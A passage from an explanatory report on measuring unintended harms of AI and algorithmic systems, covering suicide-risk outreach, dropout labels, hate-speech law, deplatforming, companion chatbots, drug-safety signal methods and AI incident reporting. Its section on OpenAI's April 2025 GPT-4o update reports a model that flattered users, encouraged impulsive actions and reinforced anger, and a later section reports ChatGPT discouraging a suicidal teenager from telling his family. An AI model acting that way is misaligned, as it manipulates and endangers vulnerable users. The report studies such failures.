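| All external causes | 0.99 (0.80 to 1.23) | 1.07 (0.91 to 1.27) | 1.06 (0.90 to 1.25) |
| All causes | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15) | 1.04 (0.95 to 1.13) | 1.03 (0.95 to 1.12) |

Total deaths serve here as a check for harm. The two-year result makes a rise of more than 12% unlikely, but it cannot show whether the programme prevents suicides. Dent and colleagues suggest that it may prevent attempts without preventing deaths, because people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and use more lethal methods. This is plausible, but the data would look much the same if the programme had prevented a tenth of suicides.

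Poor delivery is a weaker explanation for the later result. Clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99% by September 2021, according to McCarthy's slides on the programme, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

The programme's reach also limits what it can achieve. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, Ronald Kessler, who helped design the model, said that the top 0.1% of patients by predicted risk account for only 2% to 3% of suicides in the veterans' health service. Kessler thinks a different model, applied to patients who had recently been in hospital, would for the same money find three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide.

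In June 2025 the health service introduced REACH VET 2.0, which adds risk factors such as military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. Journalists had reported that the old model gave more weight to being a white man than to risks that mainly affect women. The evaluations above cover only the old model. David Shulkin, who led the department when the programme began, told Government Executive that research had shown it was saving lives. The published studies support a claim of fewer suicide attempts, but they do not show that the programme saved lives.

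### A cut-off in school dropout scores

When a system treats people differently above and below a cut-off, researchers can compare people just above it with people just below it. Wisconsin's education department used such a cut-off in its Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023. The system estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to help high-risk pupils first.

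*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that labels pupils by their risk of not graduating on time, using data on about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. However, this accuracy does not show that the labels helped anyone.

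For most pupils, the high-risk label applied when the estimated chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. A pupil at 75% and one at 76% had almost the same prospects, but only the pupil at 75% received the label. The researchers fitted a line to graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at that point. This method is called regression discontinuity.

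The high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label, compared with the low-risk one, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero. The study began with a very large number of pupils, but only 1,888 were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to enter the main comparison.

The method works only if graduation rates would have changed smoothly across the cut-off without the label. A jump at the cut-off in something that schools recorded before the label, such as earlier test scores, would suggest that the pupils on each side already differed. An unusual number of pupils just on one side could mean that someone had adjusted scores to get help for particular children. Perdomo and colleagues found similar results when they changed how close to the cut-off a pupil had to be to be included.

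Even a clear jump would not show that more pupils graduated overall. Suppose counsellors spent less time with moderate-risk pupils to help high-risk ones. If graduation rose by 2.4 points on one side of the cut-off and fell by 2.4 on the other, the study would measure a benefit of 4.8 points although the total had not changed. Comparing whole schools with and without the system could reveal this. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a similar kind of system in 73 Midwestern schools. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

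It is also hard to learn why the labels might have worked. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no set response to a high-risk score and did not systematically record what the schools did.

Graduation is a broader outcome than accuracy, but it doesn't measure how being labelled high risk affects a child who learns of the label. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil objected that labelling children this way meant "you're not even giving them a chance". Researchers could look for this harm by asking pupils whether they feel they belong at school and what they think their teachers expect of them.

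An average effect can also hide who gets help. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the system gave White pupils scores of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached the White pupils before the others, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

Perdomo and colleagues think the state could do as well without individual predictions. They built one model from all the data and another using only facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of pupils each model scored lowest, 61% of the full model's group graduated, compared with 68% of the simpler model's group. They argue that extra help would achieve about as much in either group, because most of the pupils have plenty of room to improve. This assumes the same help works equally well for both groups, which the study did not test. The simpler model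 would also miss struggling pupils in good schools.

### Germany's law on online hate

Unlike the experiments on feeds, studies of content moderation can measure harm to people who never use the platform. Platforms find hateful posts using both automated systems and user reports. In 2017 Germany passed a law, NetzDG, that allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly.

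*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied 10,080 attacks and other incidents against refugees between 2016 and 2019, before and after Germany's online content moderation law, NetzDG, took effect. The researchers expected the law to have most effect where many people followed the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. For each standard deviation more AfD followers per head in a municipality, incidents fell by a further 1% after the law. The size of this fall is uncertain, partly because it was estimated on a scale where differences approximate percentages only when counts are large, and most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter.

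This is another difference-in-differences design, which assumes that without the law, incidents would have followed the same trend in places with many AfD followers and places with few. The trends were similar in the seven quarters before the law. A general decline in hostility in right-wing areas is also an unlikely explanation, because incidents became relatively more common after the law in places where more people had voted for the AfD.

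The researchers then tested the law's effect on all hate crimes by comparing Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of 21 other countries. This average had closely followed Germany's hate-crime rate before the law. After the law passed, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the average predicted. To judge whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law. The p-value was 0.045, or 1 in 22, which is the method's result when the real case stands out more than all 21 others. Lithuania made up 55% of the synthetic Germany, but the result was similar without it.

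The evidence from the platforms is easier to misread. Among Twitter users whose posts had been in the most toxic quarter before the law, toxicity in posts about refugees fell by 19%. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, as with the veterans, because the researchers chose these users for their extreme posts. The fall was 5% among AfD followers, whom the researchers did not choose for their posts. Both figures also come from posts that were still online, so measured toxicity would fall if Twitter deleted hateful posts, even if people kept writing just as many.

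Results for other outcomes were mixed. The number of people using the affected platforms rose by about 8% relative to other sites and countries. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. Attacks by several people fell about twice as much as attacks by one person. This suggests that the law made group attacks harder to organise, but the researchers could count the attackers in only 9% of cases.

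A platform that counted only hateful posts would have missed the fall in violence, which is the strongest argument for the law. It would also have missed a possible harm to free speech. Germany fell from third place for freedom of expression in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 in an index based on experts' opinions. Jiménez Durán and colleagues do not know whether the law contributed to this decline, and they warn against treating their results as blanket support for moderation. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, suggest that platforms could use language models to soften hateful wording, which may distort debate less than deleting posts.

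### Following users who move elsewhere

Displacement can distort a count of posts on one platform, but not a count of attacks. Suppose 1,000 people each spend 10 hours a month on a site. The site closes, and each person then spends 9 more hours a month on similar sites. The closure appears to remove 10,000 hours of use a month, but total use falls by only 1,000.

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examines six occasions on which Facebook removed known members of hate organisations. On average, the removals reduced the amount of hateful content that the organisations' audiences viewed and produced on Facebook. Both researchers worked for Meta, which gave them access to detailed data that outsiders rarely get. Their outcomes don't show whether some of the audience looked for hateful content elsewhere.

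*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* measured what people read as well as what they posted on several sites. After Parler, a network popular with the American far right, went offline in January 2021, its users became more active on other fringe platforms. Their total activity on such platforms did not fall significantly. The paper's authors warn that research on public posts at one or two sites will underestimate displacement, because users scatter and some move to less public services such as Telegram.

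These results are compatible. Facebook removed a few leaders from a platform where their followers had many other reasons to stay, whereas Parler's users lost the whole site. The Parler result also comes from a period of exceptional political unrest. The total may still have fallen there, though not by a statistically significant amount.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites after Reddit imposed sanctions on them. They tracked each community's daily activity and matched individual users' accounts across the move. Both communities became less active, but r/The_Donald's users showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on the new site. An evaluator who only counted posts could conclude that the sanctions worked and miss the signs that a smaller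 group had become more extreme.

Researchers can best measure displacement by recruiting people before a ban and following them across all the sites they use. They still need to measure an outcome such as violent crime, because an hour on a small extremist site may do more harm than an hour on a large platform.

### Following companion users for a year

Displacement can also mean that time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. To study this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, ran a panel study, which surveys the same people more than once. They surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later.

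People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (0.17 standard deviations less for each standard deviation of use), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two associations gives a very small difference in wellbeing, about 0.02 standard deviations. Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later after the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use.

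Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that companions displace human contact. However, they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen. As in the four-week ChatGPT trial, some other event, such as a move to a new city, could also have caused both heavier use and lower wellbeing.

Dropout adds further doubt. Nearly two thirds of participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. People who had been happier or had used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for these differences but could not correct for unmeasured ones. If heavy users who were doing well dropped out more often than those who were doing badly, companions would look more harmful than they are.

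Earlier studies had conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues cite studies, including a longitudinal one by Folk and Dunn (2026), that link companions with problems such as loneliness, heavy reliance or less social contact offline. They also cite others that found less loneliness. They argue that earlier longitudinal studies did not look closely enough at how people's use changes over time.

The choice of outcome could explain part of the disagreement. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI for social purposes. Those with closer bonds to an AI were much more likely to say that it met their need for connection, but their loneliness differed only slightly from other users'. A company that asked only whether its AI met this need would get a much more favourable result than one that measured loneliness. Because participants were surveyed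 only once, the study cannot show whether loneliness came before or after the bond.

The randomised experiment in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks is better evidence than panel studies that AI can reduce human contact, although its participants mostly used AI for practical tasks. Panel studies could provide stronger evidence by measuring contact in every survey and surveying people at least three times. Researchers could also use eligibility cut-offs. For example, if a companion service barred anyone under 18, they could compare people just before and just after their eighteenth birthday, provided that other rights gained at 18 did not affect the same outcomes.

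### Outcomes the system could not have changed

Researchers can test many of these comparisons with a negative control, an outcome that the suspected bias would affect but the system could not plausibly affect. If the negative control changes too, something other than the system is probably responsible. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used Germany's homicide rate, because a general change in policing might affect it but a law on online posts was unlikely to change it much. They found no clear effect on homicides (p = 0.44).

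The veterans' data allow a similar check. Outreach about suicide is unlikely to have had much effect on deaths from disease within six months. The figure for "all other causes" in the table of deaths, which consists largely of deaths from disease, rose by 12% in the top risk group and 11% in the group below it. These similar increases suggest that the two groups followed similar trends, at least for disease.

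Total deaths appeared to fall slightly in the top group relative to the lower-risk group because the change was measured in percentage points. The lower-risk group was older and had a higher death rate to begin with, so the same percentage rise in both groups added more deaths there. Dent and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ratios, and their estimates for total deaths were slightly above 1.

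Researchers could ask users of companion chatbots about events that a chatbot is very unlikely to cause, such as a relative dying or an employer closing. If heavy users had experienced more of these events, the events might explain their lower wellbeing instead of the chatbot.

A negative control can only reveal a bias that affects it. If German police had become less likely to record an assault as a hate crime, the homicide rate would not have changed, and the law would have appeared to reduce violence. To detect that, researchers would need a count of all assaults, whatever motive the police recorded.

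## Finding unexpected harm after release

Most studies begin with a list of outcomes and can miss harms that are not on the list. After a medicine goes on sale, drug regulators look for such harms by searching reports and health records for problems that are more common than expected. AI companies and outside researchers have begun to search users' complaints and conversations in a similar way. A company can get stronger evidence by withholding a feature from some users at random, but only if it measures the right outcomes.

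### Reports of side effects

Patients, doctors and drug companies send regulators reports of medical problems that people had after taking a drug. The person reporting doesn't have to know whether the drug was responsible, so the reports can include problems that nobody predicted.

To decide which problems to investigate, analysts compare each product's reports with those about other products. Let a be the number of reports about a product that mention a particular problem, and b the number that don't. Let c and d be the same counts for all other products. The proportional reporting ratio is

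PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about one product mention sleep loss, compared with 100 of 10,000 about other products. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the ratio is 3, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a common rule for flagging a problem. The rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of 2 or more, an interval entirely above 1, and a score of at least 4 on the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance. Sleep loss has a chi-squared score of 31 and meets all four criteria.

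This result is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It does not show that the product's users are three times as likely to lose sleep. The 30 reports could come from a population of ten thousand users or ten million, and many people who lost sleep may never have reported it. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that such reports about a drug leave out everyone who took it and had no problem, so analysts cannot calculate a risk from them.

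The ratio can change even if nobody's sleep changes. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 reports were complaints about a billing fault, which the company then fixes. The next year, 30 of 500 reports mention sleep loss, and the ratio doubles to 6.

US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to screen its database of drug reports regularly and publish new signals every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* warns that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the agency has found a risk or a cause. After investigating, the agency may change the drug's label, ask for more data or do nothing.

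Academic researchers also search these databases, but few of their signals lead to further study. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 newly published signals and found that none had been confirmed. Earlier, they found that 52 of 63 published case reports of suspected side effects had received no detailed evaluation. These figures show that finding a signal is much easier than resolving it, though they do not show how regulators treat their own signals.

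Reports can still be valuable when somebody follows them up. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors noticed individual cases first, and researchers later found from pooled US reports that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

### Scanning every diagnosis at once

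Health records include people who had no problems, so analysts can use them to calculate rates. But there are thousands of possible diagnoses, and doctors may record the same harm under several of them. TreeScan, a method that the statistician Martin Kulldorff proposed in 2003, searches for an excess of cases in single diagnoses and in groups of related ones. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes a tree of diagnoses that runs from broad categories, such as all diseases of the digestive system, down to single conditions, such as a bowel that has stopped moving.

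The program compares the observed number of cases, O, with the expected number, E, on every branch. In a common version, a branch with more cases than expected gets the score

O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

Invented figures for a new product could look like this:

| Diagnosis | Expected | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 10 | 17 | 2.0 |
| Disrupted body clock | 10 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Nightmares | 10 | 15 | 1.1 |
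| Sleepwalking | 10 | 14 | 0.7 |
| All four sleep disorders | 40 | 62 | 5.2 |

None of the four diagnoses stands out alone, but the group has a much higher score than any of them.

The program then adjusts for the number of branches it searched. It simulates many sets of records in which the product has no effect, and notes the highest score in each set. A real score counts only if it exceeds the highest score in at least 95% of the simulations. If a tree had 1,000 unrelated branches, chance would produce a score of 5.2 or more somewhere about half the time, so the excess of sleep disorders would not count. With twice as many people and the same percentage excess, the score would double to about 10.3, which chance would produce in fewer than one search in 100.

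*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) found 44 studies of TreeScan. Of the 31 that applied it to a practical question, 16 concerned vaccines and 10 concerned drugs. A hospital could use TreeScan on an AI alert by scanning every diagnosis recorded on wards with the alert and on similar wards without it. The scan would miss anything that doctors do not record, such as a decline in nurses' skills. TreeScan would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because the company running the chatbot does not normally have users' health records.

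### Checking repeatedly

Regulators want to find a harm quickly, so they check the data every week or month. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. Statisticians reduce this risk with a method called MaxSPRT. Before monitoring starts, they simulate the whole period many times, assuming there is no real effect. They choose a threshold that the score, calculated as in TreeScan, crosses at least once in only 5% of the simulations. During monitoring, they raise an alarm the first time the real score crosses that threshold.

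This corrects for chance but not for bias, which can cause more false alarms. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used the records of people vaccinated against swine flu in 2009 and 2010. They chose 93 negative controls, outcomes that the vaccine was not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe, and checked them every month for nine months. Any alarm was therefore false:

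| Correction | False alarms, compared with patients a year earlier | False alarms, compared with the same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated checks | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| For bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| For both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

To correct for bias, they measured how far the negative controls' results typically strayed from zero. Let β be the estimated effect (the logarithm of the relative risk) and s its standard error, which measures chance variation. If the controls' errors have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the corrected test for a single check uses

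z = (β − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

Suppose a vaccine appears to raise a risk by 50%, which makes β 0.41, and s is 0.1. Without correction, z is about 4, which is strong evidence of harm. If μ and σ are both 0.2, z falls to 0.9, which chance and bias could easily produce. Comparing people with themselves needed almost no correction, so a good comparison group can do more to prevent false alarms than a statistical adjustment.

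Changes in record-keeping can also mislead. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early US test of weekly monitoring in which an old whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. The recorded rate of seizures had been changing over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A chatbot company that gets better at recognising distressed users will have the same problem, because it will count more of them even if there are no more than before.

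### Reports and incidents involving AI

Dai and colleagues want similar reporting systems for AI, an idea they first proposed in 2025. Anyone affected by a particular AI system, including a user's relatives or a hospital's patients, could report a bad experience. The organisation running the scheme would combine the reports over time and decide in advance what patterns would lead to action, such as returning to an earlier version of the AI system. Dai and colleagues knew of no scheme for AI in mainstream use that did all of this.

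Dai and colleagues argue that combining the reports is essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must answer each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. By contrast, US health agencies search vaccine reports for patterns and have found real side effects that way.

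Who runs a reporting scheme also affects what it can achieve. A company can fix its own product and knows how many people use it, but it may ignore or hide what it finds. An outside group can publicise a problem, but it may know little about usage and often depends on temporary funding. Organised campaigns could flood either with reports. People also cannot report a harm they haven't noticed, as with the Turkish students who learned less with an ordinary chatbot.

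Incident databases already record harms from many AI systems, mostly using news stories. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, which had more than 1,200 entries. She identified six ways the harms arose: systems designed to do harm, misuse, attacks on a system, failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage where people use it. In a random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved a failure of the AI.

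This doesn't mean that AI failures cause nearly half of all harm from AI. As Hoffmann explains, the database overrepresents striking events, as press coverage does. It also misses harms that don't occur as a single event, such as the effect of companion chatbots on relationships or of heavy AI use on education. Many of the off-target effects in earlier sections are of this kind.

Hoffmann's example from Chicago shows why unexpected harms are hard to see. The police installed sensors that detect gunfire by sound, and officers responded to about 70 of their alerts a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who called the emergency number, and were less likely to make an arrest. Someone who waited longer for the police would have had no reason to suspect the sensors. Evaluators found the delay by examining response times to emergency calls, which the sensors were not meant to change.

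Sometimes an overall percentage is enough to reveal a possible problem. Software that looked for cheating in an English test taken by applicants for British visas flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which was good reason to doubt the software. Staff reviewed the flagged tests and still declared more than half of them invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.

Surveys can measure how common a bad experience is, because they also include people who didn't have one. In 2023 Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, told a US Senate subcommittee about an internal survey of Instagram users in which about one in eight of those under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. A count of complaints would have missed everyone who did not file one. Surveys are biased if people with bad experiences are more willing to answer,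 and they cover only the experiences their designers ask about.

In 2020 and 2021, volunteers for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, installed a browser extension and reported YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

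### Searching conversations for signs of harm

Companies that run chatbots can search their users' conversations, including those of people who never complain. Anthropic built a system called Clio that groups similar conversations and uses its model Claude to label the groups. Staff can then notice kinds of use they did not think to look for.

Other searches are for specific problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

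| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 0.07% of users are in crisis, and a classifier detects all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.17% of users, and most of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI says that its method has to tolerate some false alarms and that its estimates may change materially.

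The figures show that a chatbot talks with very large numbers of vulnerable people, so even a small effect on them could matter a great deal. Even perfect figures would not show that ChatGPT had harmed these people, because some people in any large population have psychosis or think about suicide.

OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut undesirable replies in these conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Both figures concern the model's replies, and OpenAI gave no figures for what happened to the users afterwards.

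### Holdout groups and staggered release

To measure a feature's effect on users, a company can keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users who do not receive it. It can also release the feature in stages, in random order, and compare users who have it with users still waiting. The South Korean hospitals that switched on a cardiac-arrest alert one after another used this second design. These are the strongest methods available to a company already releasing a product, because chance decides who gets the feature.

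Large companies can also detect effects that no academic trial could. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and a new version raises this by a tenth. A test with two equal groups and 80% power would need about 2.4 million users in each group to detect the increase. If a company with 800 million users gives almost all of them the new version, chance hardly affects the rate measured in that group, so the company would need to keep only about 1.1 million users (0.14%) on the old version.

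However, if a company counts the troubles that users mention, a friendlier version might look more harmful only because people reveal more to it. Surveys, or hospital records from users who agree to share them, would help to show whether users actually have more troubles. Over a longer period, a holdout can also reveal small losses that each stayed within a guardrail's margin.

A company could measure how people would fare without any chatbot by randomising the order in which people on a waiting list get access to a new product. A holdout that uses an older version of the chatbot cannot provide this comparison.

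Holdout experiments raise ethical problems. If the withheld feature fixes a safety problem, people in the holdout remain exposed for longer. If the feature does harm, a company might be tempted to leave it running until the result is certain. Most users also don't know they are in an experiment. The company can reduce these problems by deciding in advance when to stop the experiment, letting an independent safety board see the results, and asking for consent before it collects sensitive information.

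Keeping some users on an old version also has commercial costs. Engineers have to maintain it, and the company gives up any extra revenue the new version would bring in from those users, who may also complain or leave. Companies also have a reason not to look for harm, because a finding could later appear in court, as Meta's internal research did.

In a staggered release, no one waits long for the feature, but the comparison ends once everyone has it. A three-week release can reveal a rise in complaints but not a loss of skill that takes a year.

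### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked useful on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

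| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users liked the update and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly "off" |
| A specific test for flattery | Not part of the release process |

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal discussion channel about the problem. According to both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the figures from users were good.

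Users complained at once. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. Dai and colleagues think the company responded this quickly partly because of luck. The flattery affected nearly everyone and examples of it made funny posts, so complaints spread quickly on X. Reports on Reddit of users developing delusions over several weeks did not get as quick a response.

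OpenAI calls the trial with users an A/B test, which normally means a randomised comparison of two versions, so it probably identified correctly which version people preferred. A longer or larger trial would have measured that preference more precisely without revealing the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues later found a similar conflict between which chatbot people preferred and which left them more satisfied with their social lives.

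OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the data from users looked good. These changes make the company more likely to catch flattery next time. But most of them still concern the chatbot's replies or users' opinions of it, so they might not catch a harm that users enjoy and testers do not recognise.

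The withdrawal did not remove the problem entirely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the company had restored one of them. GPT-5, which became the default model in August, was less flattering, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, which still gave the company a reason to favor a more flattering model.

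### What lawsuits and case reports can show

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself that April. According to the investigation, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

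Individual cases can show how a harm might happen. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and when, and whether its safeguards worked. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, a problem that many tests with short prompts would not reveal. If a patient's symptoms fade when they stop using a product and return when they start again, doctors also have some evidence that the product contributed. But people in crisis often begin treatment when they stop using the product, which could also explain the improvement.

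A collection of cases cannot show whether a chatbot raises the total number of deaths. At roughly the world suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have discussed suicide with it. The cases also leave out people in danger whom the chatbot helped.

The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose a chatbot raised every user's risk by 5%, which would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year. If it multiplies the risk by R and prevents no deaths, the share of deaths among users that would not have occurred without it is

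(R − 1) / R

For R = 1.05, the probability that the chatbot caused a given user's death is just under 5%. A civil court usually asks whether a product more likely than not caused a particular death. With statistics alone, a family could show this only if R were greater than 2. The chatbot could therefore cause thousands of deaths without any family being able to prove its case from the average risk. A family with a damning transcript might still win, because the transcript would be much stronger evidence about that one death than the average risk is.

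Lawsuits can also force an organisation to examine a system. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. People had complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. Because the errors were in the code, the court could establish the cause without a control group.

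### What the law requires

EU and US rules divide the duty to monitor among several organisations:

| Rules | Who must act | What they must look for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, with help from the organisations that use them | Whether the system still meets the act's requirements; serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Systemic risks; serious incidents |
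| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Systemic risks, including risks to wellbeing |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions |

The AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and medical devices as high-risk. Providers of these systems must collect and analyse data on how they perform throughout their life. Providers must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights. The reporting duty is narrower for medical devices, which have their own reporting rules. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025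 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Hoffmann thinks such assessments could help prevent integration harm. But they are predictions, and can miss the same harms as a list of outcomes.

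The Digital Services Act goes furthest in covering harms unrelated to a product's purpose. At least once a year, the largest platforms must assess risks that include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Approved researchers can ask for access to the platforms' data. But the act lets each company choose how to measure wellbeing and doesn't require a control group. It applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine.

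In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals have 10 working days to report such a death. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study some higher-risk devices after release. These rules don't cover software that US law does not class as a device, such as wellness apps and certain tools that let doctors check the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA is moving device reports into the same database as drug reports, but its quarterly list of safety signals covers only drugs and biological products.

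These incident rules cover off-target harms, such as a patient dying because a nurse was answering a false sepsis alarm for someone else. But somebody would first have to suspect that the alarm contributed to the death. In the trial of kidney alerts, each of the extra deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals could have looked like an ordinary death. Researchers noticed the excess because they had randomised the alerts and counted every death. None of these laws generally requires a company or hospital to randomise or to count all deaths.
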